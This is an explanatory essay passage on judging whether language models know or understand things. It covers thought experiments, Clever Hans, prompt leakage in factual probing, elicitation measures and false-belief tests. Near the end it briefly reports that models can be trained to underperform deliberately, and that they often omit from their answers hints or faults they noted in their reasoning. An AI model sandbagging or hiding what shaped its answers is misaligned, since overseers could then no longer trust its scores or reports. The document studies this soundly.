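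In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. The person follows the instructions to work out which symbols to send back when messages in Chinese come in, and readers outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the replies. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that because a computer only follows instructions of this kind, running a program can never be enough for understanding. This argument counts against model-based accounts as well as ability-based ones, because EQUATION is a program too.

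The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system. The whole room, including the book, might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, just as a brain can understand English even though no single cell in it does. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book and leave the room. The person would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics responded that the same head would now be running a second set of abilities, and that asking the English speaker about them proves nothing. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, objects instead that Searle leaves it unclear what mechanism would ever justify saying that a system understands.

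Ned Block's 1981 argument is aimed more precisely at accounts based on ability. He described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation up to a certain length, say an hour. It would pass any test that fits into an hour, but it would look up each reply much as a jukebox finds a record. LOOK-UP is a small machine of this type, and a question about 2.5 seconds exposes a gap in what it stores. Block's machine has no such gaps, so changing the questions wouldn't expose it.

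Nobody could build Block's machine, however. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion made sense, that would leave 10⁵¹, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block wanted to show that intelligence can't simply consist in the capacity to give sensible answers, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. But answers can still be strong evidence, because any real system that copes with a huge range of new questions must be using something more compact than a complete list. It might be using an internal model of the topic, or shortcuts that work on most of the questions people ask.

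Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of doubt to language models in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language, the words themselves, cannot learn what they mean, because meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and takes the place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

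One reply is that a model's words are connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can talk about him because our use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who did. Chen and colleagues report both this argument and the objection that a proper connection requires senses or an intention to communicate.

Another reply is that the argument covers fewer systems than it once did. Many current models learn from images and from people's reactions to their answers as well as from text. Trott notes that Bender and Koller accepted that models trained on images or in social interaction might achieve partial understanding. Chat models also give sensible answers to requests like the islander's, though they were trained on far more text than two people's letters, including a lot about bears.

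Trott's own objection is that if we are certain in advance that a language model can't understand, we have to conclude that any test of understanding it passes is a bad test, and perhaps stop using that test for people too. He prefers to turn the proposed requirements into things that researchers can look for. For example, someone who holds that understanding a story means building a mental picture of the situation it describes could run experiments to find out how far a particular model does anything like that.

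## How much of a correct answer comes from the prompt

When a model answers a question correctly only after someone has adjusted the prompt, the four views disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Someone who takes knowing to be answering correctly only has to report the prompt and the score. But anyone who credits a model with whatever a suitable prompt brings out must also show that the prompt didn't supply the answer. Psychologists faced the same problem in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

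### The horse and the questioner

A horse called Clever Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to read, count, add and name the day of the week for a given date. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, a panel of 13 experts looked for trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing how the horse answered when the questioner knew the right answer with how he answered when nobody present knew it.

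| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In the addition tests, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. They then repeated each problem knowing the sum.

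Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. (Horse Journals gives the 6% as his score when von Osten didn't know the answers, but that was a separate experiment.) Hans took his cues from the questioners' head movements. They leaned forward slightly after asking, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without meaning to, and he stopped.

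Hans was skilled at watching people. Nobody had cheated, and a weak control could easily have failed to reveal the cue. When Hans wore an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see, which would have raised the score without sight from 24% to about 53%.

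Pfungst also discounted some of the right answers. Hans tended to tap three times whatever the question, so a correct "three" meant very little.

### Supplying answers by choosing prompts

Telling a model to output 57 openly puts the answer in the prompt. Choosing a separate prompt for each question also puts the answer in the prompt, but less visibly. On an exam with four options per question, a tester needs only four prompts, from "answer A" to "answer D". If the tester keeps the best result on each question, a model that follows these instructions scores 100%, although each prompt alone would score about 25% if the right answers were evenly spread.

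Choosing among repeated attempts has a similar effect, since ten random guesses at one of these questions include the correct answer 94% of the time.

We can measure the tester's help in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of four prompts takes two bits, and so does naming one of four answers. A tester who picks a prompt separately for each of 100 questions can therefore supply 200 bits, enough to specify the whole answer key. A tester who picks one prompt out of 1,000 and uses it throughout supplies at most about 10 bits for all 100 questions.

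Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts adds only about 10 bits of information, but it can still produce a misleading score. If the model is guessing under every prompt, most prompts will score near 25 out of 100, but the luckiest will probably score about 39. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The lucky prompt will drop back to about 25 on the new questions, while a prompt that helps the model will keep its advantage.

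Developing a prompt on one set of questions and testing it on another keeps the prompt from containing the answers to particular test questions. But the prompt can still contain information that applies to both sets, such as which answers are common.

### Prompts learned from other facts

Petroni and colleagues tested BERT's knowledge of facts with hand-written sentences. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found better wordings automatically and raised the score from 31.1% to 39.6%. They chose the wordings using facts that weren't in the test. A later method, AutoPrompt, searched for any string of tokens that worked, even if it looked odd.

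Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the prompt's words with a soft prompt, which is made of vectors (lists of numbers) like those the model uses for its input tokens. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to make correct answers more likely. With 800 training facts per relation, this method, OptiPrompt, raised BERT-base's score on the test from 31.1% to 48.6%.

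Zhong and colleagues found that some answers in this test can be predicted from others, so we can't conclude that BERT knew half as many facts again as the hand-written sentences had shown. That conclusion would require each fact to be no help in predicting another, just as learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't tell anyone where John Donne was born. But when the question is which continent something is on, the answer is Antarctica 72% of the time. A simple program that learned which words in a name go with which answers got 24.6% of the test right without any language model. On questions about manufacturers it got 62.0%, because it could learn that BMW makes things with "BMW" in their names.

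As a control, Zhong and colleagues tuned soft prompts on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contain no learned facts. With these prompts, the random model still got 19.9% of answers right, compared with 50.8% for the trained model. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers came from prompts that made it give the most common answer every time.

The 31-point difference is not an exact measure of how much BERT knew. BERT may also have known some of the facts that the random network got right, and a prompt may exploit patterns in the answers more easily in a trained network. For example, AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, but on the trained one it found strings that produced the most common answer over 95% of the time for six relations. One of these strings, which began "explorers voting municipal", made BERT answer "bishop" whenever the question was what position someone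 had held.

Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test into easy and hard facts. The easy facts are those that either the simple program or a version of BERT retrained after randomizing some or all of its weights could predict from the training facts.

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% |
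| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Most of the improvement is on the easy facts. AutoPrompt gained almost 27 points on them and only about two on the hard facts. OptiPrompt gained nearly nine points on the hard facts. This is fair evidence that BERT had stored some facts that the hand-written sentences failed to retrieve, although the controls may not have caught every pattern.

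Ordinary wording can have the same effect as a strange string of tokens. BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time when the prompt used "has the position of", and 50.9% of the time when it used "has the position of a". "Bishop" was the right answer for 27.3% of the people in the test. Because the second prompt produces "bishop" so often, a correct "bishop" is little evidence that BERT knows the person's position.

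In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) changed the questions instead of the prompts, building a second test in which every answer for a given relation was right equally often. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on the original test to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers for each relation still made up 52% of its replies on average, although the five most common right answers now covered less than 8% of the questions. The researchers also hid the subject, as in "blank was born in blank". For more than half the relations, BERT-large's answers without a subject correlated strongly with its answers when the subject was included. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports the same kind of bias in prompts without a subject.

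In one comparison, Cao and colleagues tested two prompts for finding out where somebody worked. The prompt "was born in" scored 40.3%, while "used to work in" scored 11.0%. They concluded that scores on the original test measured how well a prompt matched the common answers, not what the model knew.

Their own figures suggest that this goes too far. Always giving the commonest answer would score about 22% on the original test and under 2% on the new one. BERT-large beat that strategy by 8 points on the original and by 15 on the new test, so it must have been using the subjects. (This needn't mean that it knew the facts, since a model can guess from an Italian name that someone was born in Rome.)

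Learned prompts don't need a person to write them, but the facts used to train them can still help the model answer, as a person's hints would. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, said it was still unclear whether scores improved because the prompts had leaked new knowledge into the models.

### What worked examples contribute

Few-shot examples contain answers too, though to other questions. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced those answers with random ones to test whether models learn from them. In a task like judging film reviews, the model would see 16 reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" at random, then judge a new one. They tested six models, each used in two ways, on up to 26 tasks. Scores were generally 0 to 5 points lower with random labels than with correct ones. Even examples with only wrong labels were clearly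 better than no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples therefore helped by showing the models what sort of text to expect and which replies to choose from. Randomly assigned labels can't teach a model to tell good reviews from bad ones, so in this case the prompt brought out an ability that the models already had.

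Later work found that larger models do use the labels in the examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed those labels but marked the replies against the true ones. A model that ignores the examples will still score well, and one that follows them perfectly will score 0%. Small models relied more on what they had learned in training, while large ones could follow the reversed labels and score well below chance, though GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

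Training matters as well as size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions had weakened their ability to follow reversed labels, and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about 52% of small models' replies on film reviews matched the reversed labels, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two possible replies.

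A model that can learn a reversed rule from examples can presumably learn a correct one too, so part of its few-shot score may come from what it learned from the prompt. Rerunning the test with random labels gives an estimate of how large that part is.

### Measuring the help

These controls show whether a prompt is supplying information. Two more recent methods try to measure how much help a model needs.

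Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the length of a soft prompt. The idea is that a behaviour is close to what a model does naturally if a short prompt can produce it. Training optimizes prompts of different lengths and records the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the right output. With a threshold T for good enough performance,

conditional distance = smallest number of prompt vectors for which loss ≤ T

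The table gives losses for the smallest model Nordby tested, with 70 million parameters.

| Prompt vectors | Repeating one token | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 256 | not reported | 1.01 |
| 512 | not reported | 0.994 |

If T is 1, the distance is 4 for repetition and 512 for chess, among the lengths in the table. If T is 0.9, no prompt Nordby tried was long enough for chess, even one with 1,024 vectors. Even the best chess predictions contained many illegal moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no significant ability to play chess, only bits of machinery that a long prompt could use for things like the format of a move.

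A prompt's length is only a rough measure of how much it contributes to the answer, partly because longer prompts are harder to train and sometimes did worse than shorter ones. Each vector can also hold a lot of information. A vector in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so training a five-vector prompt adjusts 3,840 numbers. Zhong and colleagues' control shows that soft prompts can make a network with no knowledge give the most common answers. A short soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that the ability was already in the model.

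Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead, and apply the count to fine-tuning. The Codex definition allowed a small amount of fine-tuning but gave no unit for measuring it. Their measure works as follows:

1. Before the model trains on each example, record its surprise at the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that answer. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/8 costs 3 bits and certainty costs nothing.
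2. Add up the surprise over all n examples.
3. After training, measure the average surprise on new questions of the same kind.

excess description length = total from step 2 − n × average from step 3

The subtraction removes the surprise that training couldn't get rid of, leaving the information that the model took from the examples and can use on new questions.

Here is an invented case with eight yes-or-no examples. At first, all three models give a probability of 1/2 to each reply.

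| Model | Surprise at each training answer (bits) | Total | 8 × average on new questions | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task but not which reply the tester wants | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has to learn the task | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Trains on random labels | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The first two models start and finish with the same accuracy, but the second needs six times as much information. The third may have memorized all eight labels, but it can't use them on new questions, so it gets no credit for them.

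When a model can already do several tasks, a single example in the prompt can be enough to show it which one is wanted. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what it takes the task to be. If it is equally likely to choose any of 16 such tasks, and each gives a different reply, one example supplies the 4 bits needed to identify the right one.

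Teaching a model new concepts should produce a different pattern, as examples are added, from showing it what the task is. Suppose a task has 100 separate concepts, and a model learns each one from its first example, saving one bit on every later question about that concept. Donoway and colleagues derive a formula for this case, which gives about 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, because most new questions are still about concepts the model hasn't seen. The figure rises to 0.30 after 179 examples and falls to 0.10 after 1,000, when most new examples repeat concepts the model has already learned. If the model only needs to find out what the task is, the figure falls from the start.

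*Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, reports that a few bits of information from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance on abilities it already had, while teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more. It also reports that teaching a model the underlying skill first, such as multiplication, cut the information it then needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, counted parameters instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a model's original score and its score after full fine-tuning, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands.

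The argument from a small number of bits is good because a few bits can't contain a whole skill such as multiplication, but they can contain a common answer. Telling a model which of seven continents is the usual answer takes under 3 bits, and the model would then get 72% of the continent questions right by always replying "Antarctica". A test for elicitation therefore needs evenly spread answers, like those in Cao and colleagues' second test. The measure also depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues have worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They say it doesn't measure understanding.

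### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. This can raise scores a great deal, and researchers disagree about whether the base model already had the ability.

One way to test whether a base model can already produce a correct answer is to give it many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had a large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding fundamentally new ones.

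A base model might also reach some of those answers by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and the advantage of reinforcement learning then persisted even with many attempts. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, reported that a model trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks solved some problems on which the base model failed however many attempts it had. So the first result may hold for only some training runs.

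Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of the training method doesn't settle the question. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its base model. The best possible outcome of such training is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

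where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model produces a right solution 1% of the time and a wrong one 99% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The right solution's odds go up by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability becomes 99.6%. On a single attempt the improvement looks enormous. But the base model would have had a 99% chance of finding the solution at least once in 500 attempts. If the right solution had started at one in a trillion, the same training would have left it at about one in 45 million.

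Li and Liu use "accessible support" to mean the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within that set more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set. Reinforcement learning and imitation can each do either. For example, a model trained to imitate its own best answers mostly becomes more reliable, while one trained to imitate a stronger model may learn to do things it practically never did before.

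Creating a new ability usually takes more than a reward for the final answer. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each step right one time in ten, the model would complete the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so there would be practically no successes to reward. If a checker approves each step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Training on the finished proofs could then give the model an ability that ordinary sampling would not have revealed.

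Li and Liu report no experiments and accept that accessible support has no single measure. Whether a behaviour is accessible also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 63% chance within 10,000. If training makes it solve the problem every time, the training has created an ability by the 100-attempt standard and elicited an existing one by the 10,000-attempt standard. Anyone who says that the base model could do it all along should therefore state the number of attempts and how someone without the answer key would recognize the successful one.

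## When a wrong answer shows that knowledge is missing

A model's score can be too high because the prompt supplied some of the answers, or too low because the model got questions wrong for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Wrong answers have four main causes, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | Example | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Nothing in the training text mentioned it | Only supplying the fact will help |
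| The model stored the fact, but this question doesn't reach it | The model can name an actor's mother, but can't name the actor when given the mother | Ask from the other direction, or let the model reason first |
| The test makes an unrelated demand | The model must reply "1" or "2" and doesn't follow the instruction | Test the same knowledge in another format |
| The model didn't give the answer it had | The model notes a mistake in the question while reasoning, then answers as if the question were sound | Read the reasoning, or ask about the mistake directly |

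The knowledge is missing altogether only in the first of the four cases. If knowing an answer means answering correctly, the difference between the cases doesn't matter, because the model doesn't know the answer in any of them. On the other views, the tester has to find the cause of the wrong answer before deciding whether the model knows the answer.

### Fair comparisons

When a machine fails where people succeed, Firestone asks whether the failure reflects a deep difference in capacity or only a superficial one. A difference in scores is good evidence of a difference in capacity only if the machine and the people faced the same obstacles.

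Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a comparison that went wrong in this way. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant nouns in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. The models may have learned something from the examples, as the people may have from their practice.

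Researchers also tend to forgive human mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. People make mistakes even on simple tests, so a model doesn't need a perfect score to match them.

### Three kinds of interference

Millière and Rathkopf list three factors that can lower a model's score even when it has the ability being tested. One is a task demand unrelated to that ability. To test a model's grammar, a researcher might show it two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask for the number of the better one. The model then has to follow the instruction as well as tell the sentences apart. The researcher can avoid this extra demand by checking which sentence the model gives the higher probability, and models often do better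 on that test.

A model can also answer wrongly because it does too little computation, which is one reason writing out steps can help. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can instead repeat its internal processing before producing a word. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because the "blank" were too big. With the same weights and the same question, the model preferred "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

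The last factor is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers have trained small models on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a model can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong because the answers it memorized earlier interfere with it. Its score on new sums improves once further training removes the memorized answers.

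It isn't always obvious whether a demand is unrelated to the ability being tested. Some models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but their scores fell when Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet. One way to settle this would be to number the letters in the prompt. If the models still failed, trouble with counting would no longer be a good explanation.

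Grzankowski and colleagues give a clearer case. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because the word may reach a model as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". They compare this to a limit of perception. A tester can check whether tokenization is the cause by putting spaces between the letters.

### Task demands and small models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way on 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

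| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read the word's probability directly |
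| Recognizing grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The gap between the two kinds of test generally shrank as models grew, and the effect of size was statistically significant for every ability except resisting a tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on digit patterns and word prediction. Both abilities appeared earlier in training on the less demanding tests. So an ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size may have been present in smaller models that failed the more demanding test.

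But guessing could explain part of the gap in the first two rows. A model that knows nothing will sometimes prefer the right answer to a listed alternative, but will almost never write it unprompted. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The right answer is $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer is $3. On questions like this, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers to both, so their preference for the right answer is little evidence that they had done the algebra.

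The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% either way. Its result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and two of the model families showed little change with size. The evidence from word prediction is stronger (p = 0.005), though predicting words is what these models are trained to do.

### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children can keep track of what other people believe. In one well-known story, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. A child who says Maxi will look in the blue cupboard has separated Maxi's belief from the facts.

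In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 192 versions of such stories. In half of the stories, the character sees the move and so has a true belief. Each story ended with where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character "goes to get" it. The researchers compared only the probabilities each model assigned to the two places, without requiring it to answer a question, so the test made few unrelated demands.

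The table shows the scores of four sizes of one base model, OLMo 2, at the end of its main training.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

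Someone who tested the 13-billion-parameter model only on false beliefs with "thinks" would be impressed by its 94%. But it scored 19% when the character had watched the move, which means that it named the old place 81% of the time even then. To measure how much the answer depends on what the character saw, we can calculate

sensitivity = false-belief score + true-belief score − 100

A model whose answers don't depend on what the character saw scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The 13-billion-parameter model scores 13 with "thinks" and 44 with "goes to get". The largest scores 33 and 58. So both models use what the character saw, but the word "thinks" makes them more likely to name the old place, whether or not that is right. The smallest model scores 4 and 2, so what the character saw makes almost no difference to its answers.

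Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation on an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how its internal states differed between "thinks" and "goes to get", then added that difference to the states for other stories. In the "goes to get" stories, this improved the model's answers about false beliefs and worsened its answers about true ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects.

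Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that the word "thinks" makes both people and language models more likely to attribute a false belief. This is reasonable in conversation, because someone who says "Alex thinks the shop is open" often means that it's closed. The models' failures on true beliefs therefore don't prove that they can't track beliefs at all.

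Harder versions ask what one character believes about another character's false belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed when they simply continued the text, giving the real state of affairs instead. Yet base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters could get full marks when the prompt included an explicit scaffold. Failing without the scaffold therefore didn't show that they lacked the ability, though a tester would still want to know how much the scaffold contributed to the correct answers.

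### Facts that only some questions reach

A model can also answer one question about a fact correctly and fail another simple question about the same fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description came first. When a question reversed the training order, the right name was no more likely than a random one. GPT-4 had the same problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

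The models can work out that a statement is true in both directions. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, they easily reverse facts given in the prompt. The problem is how training stores facts. Similarly, a person learning German may know that "Hund" means dog but be unable to think of the German word for dog.

Changing the training can remove much of the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping pieces such as names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on one reversed task, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%.

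A model can fail even a question asked in the usual order if its training text was too uniform. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. With several biographies per person, in different wordings and with the sentences in different orders, it answered well over 90% correctly.

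Probes showed that this was because a model trained on one biography per person had linked the person's employer to all the facts before it in the text. Training on varied biographies led the model to link the employer to the person's name instead, which is what a question supplies.

The model trained on one biography per person couldn't answer questions about where those people worked, so it didn't know their employers if knowing means answering the question. But it would have produced the employer if prompted with the opening of a biography, which doesn't contain the answer. A wrong answer about a fact that appeared only once in training is therefore weak evidence that the model never stored the fact.

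### Two-step questions and what reasoning recovers

A model can know two facts and still fail a question that combines them. For example, it may know that Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's calling code is 52, but fail when asked for the calling code of the country where Kahlo was born. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models got about 40% of such combined questions wrong even when they could answer both parts separately, and the rate was similar in larger models. The gap between answering the parts and answering the combined question narrowed when models wrote out and answered the intermediate questions first.

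Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested how far reasoning can help with both two-step and reversed questions. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented categories, which it couldn't have seen before. The model had to combine facts structured like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" to infer the equivalent of "dogs are warm-blooded". They then trained it with reinforcement learning to recall relevant facts before answering.

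With reasoning, the model did about as well on these two-fact inferences as it did with all the training documents in the prompt. It also did well on a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. Another approach, adding the model's own inferences to its training text, didn't measurably improve its performance on the second set. So the model had stored the separate facts but had lacked a way to combine them.

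Reasoning was much less useful for strict reversals, where no other chain of facts leads to the answer. On the invented celebrities, the model without reasoning failed completely, even with up to 16 attempts. The model with reasoning found some of the names, but did far worse than when the documents were in the prompt.

It found them indirectly. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, it listed celebrities it could recall, stated what each was known for, and checked whether that matched, so it used each fact in the direction it had learned. This only works if the right name comes up and the model remembers the description correctly. The researchers had also trained the model to produce random names from a list of only 120. If the question could be about anyone in the world, the model would have far more names to try.

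### Problems noted in the reasoning but not in the answer

Reasoning text can also show that a model noticed something its answer left out. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave models 4,623 recommendation requests, each with a faulty premise. In one, the user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. A good reply would point this out.

Seven of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. This reasoning identified the fault in roughly 24,600 of about 31,200 responses, but in 27% of those 24,600, the final answer didn't identify it. Someone who read only those answers would have concluded that the models had missed the fault.

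The rate was 73% when the request lacked a necessary detail, but only 12% when it depended on information the catalogue didn't have. Some omissions of the first kind may be reasonable, since a shop assistant may notice that a customer hasn't given a budget and suggest something anyway. The figures also cover only recommendations, and other AI models did the scoring. (On a sample of 500 final answers, they agreed with people about 95% of the time on whether the answer had identified the fault.)

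*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap with misleading hints. In 55% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 12%, it acknowledged the hint in neither, so reading the reasoning doesn't always reveal what influenced an answer. Models can also be trained to underperform, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

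### When excuses run out

With so many possible excuses for wrong answers, someone could keep claiming that a model knows something however often it fails. Grzankowski and colleagues look instead for the best explanation of the answers. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should start to suspect that the student cheated or memorized the answers. But a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. When people hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", even though they know that the story is about Noah. Asking them who built the Ark would show that they know.

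The value of a wrong answer as evidence depends on how often a model that has the knowledge would give one anyway:

odds that the knowledge is missing, after a failure = odds before × (chance of failing without the knowledge / chance of failing with it)

Suppose a model without the knowledge fails a test 95% of the time. If a model with the knowledge fails 60% of the time because the format is awkward, one failure multiplies the odds that the knowledge is missing by only about 1.6. If the test is simple and a model with the knowledge fails 5% of the time, one failure multiplies those odds by 19. Removing demands unrelated to the knowledge therefore makes a failure stronger evidence that the knowledge is missing.

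If models fail a test equally often whether or not they have the knowledge it is meant to measure, they also pass it equally often, so a pass is no evidence of knowledge either. Someone who dismisses failures on a test for this reason can't treat passes on it as evidence of knowledge.

A more moderate position, in line with Gwern's remark that sampling can't prove absence, is that each failure is weak evidence of missing knowledge but failures can add up. Suppose a model with the knowledge fails 90% of the time and a model without it fails 99% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of knowledge by 10, while a failure multiplies the odds against it by only 1.1. A little over 30 independent failures would multiply the odds against knowledge by 20. The failures would have to come from different kinds of test, because repeating one badly worded question mostly repeats the same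 mistake.

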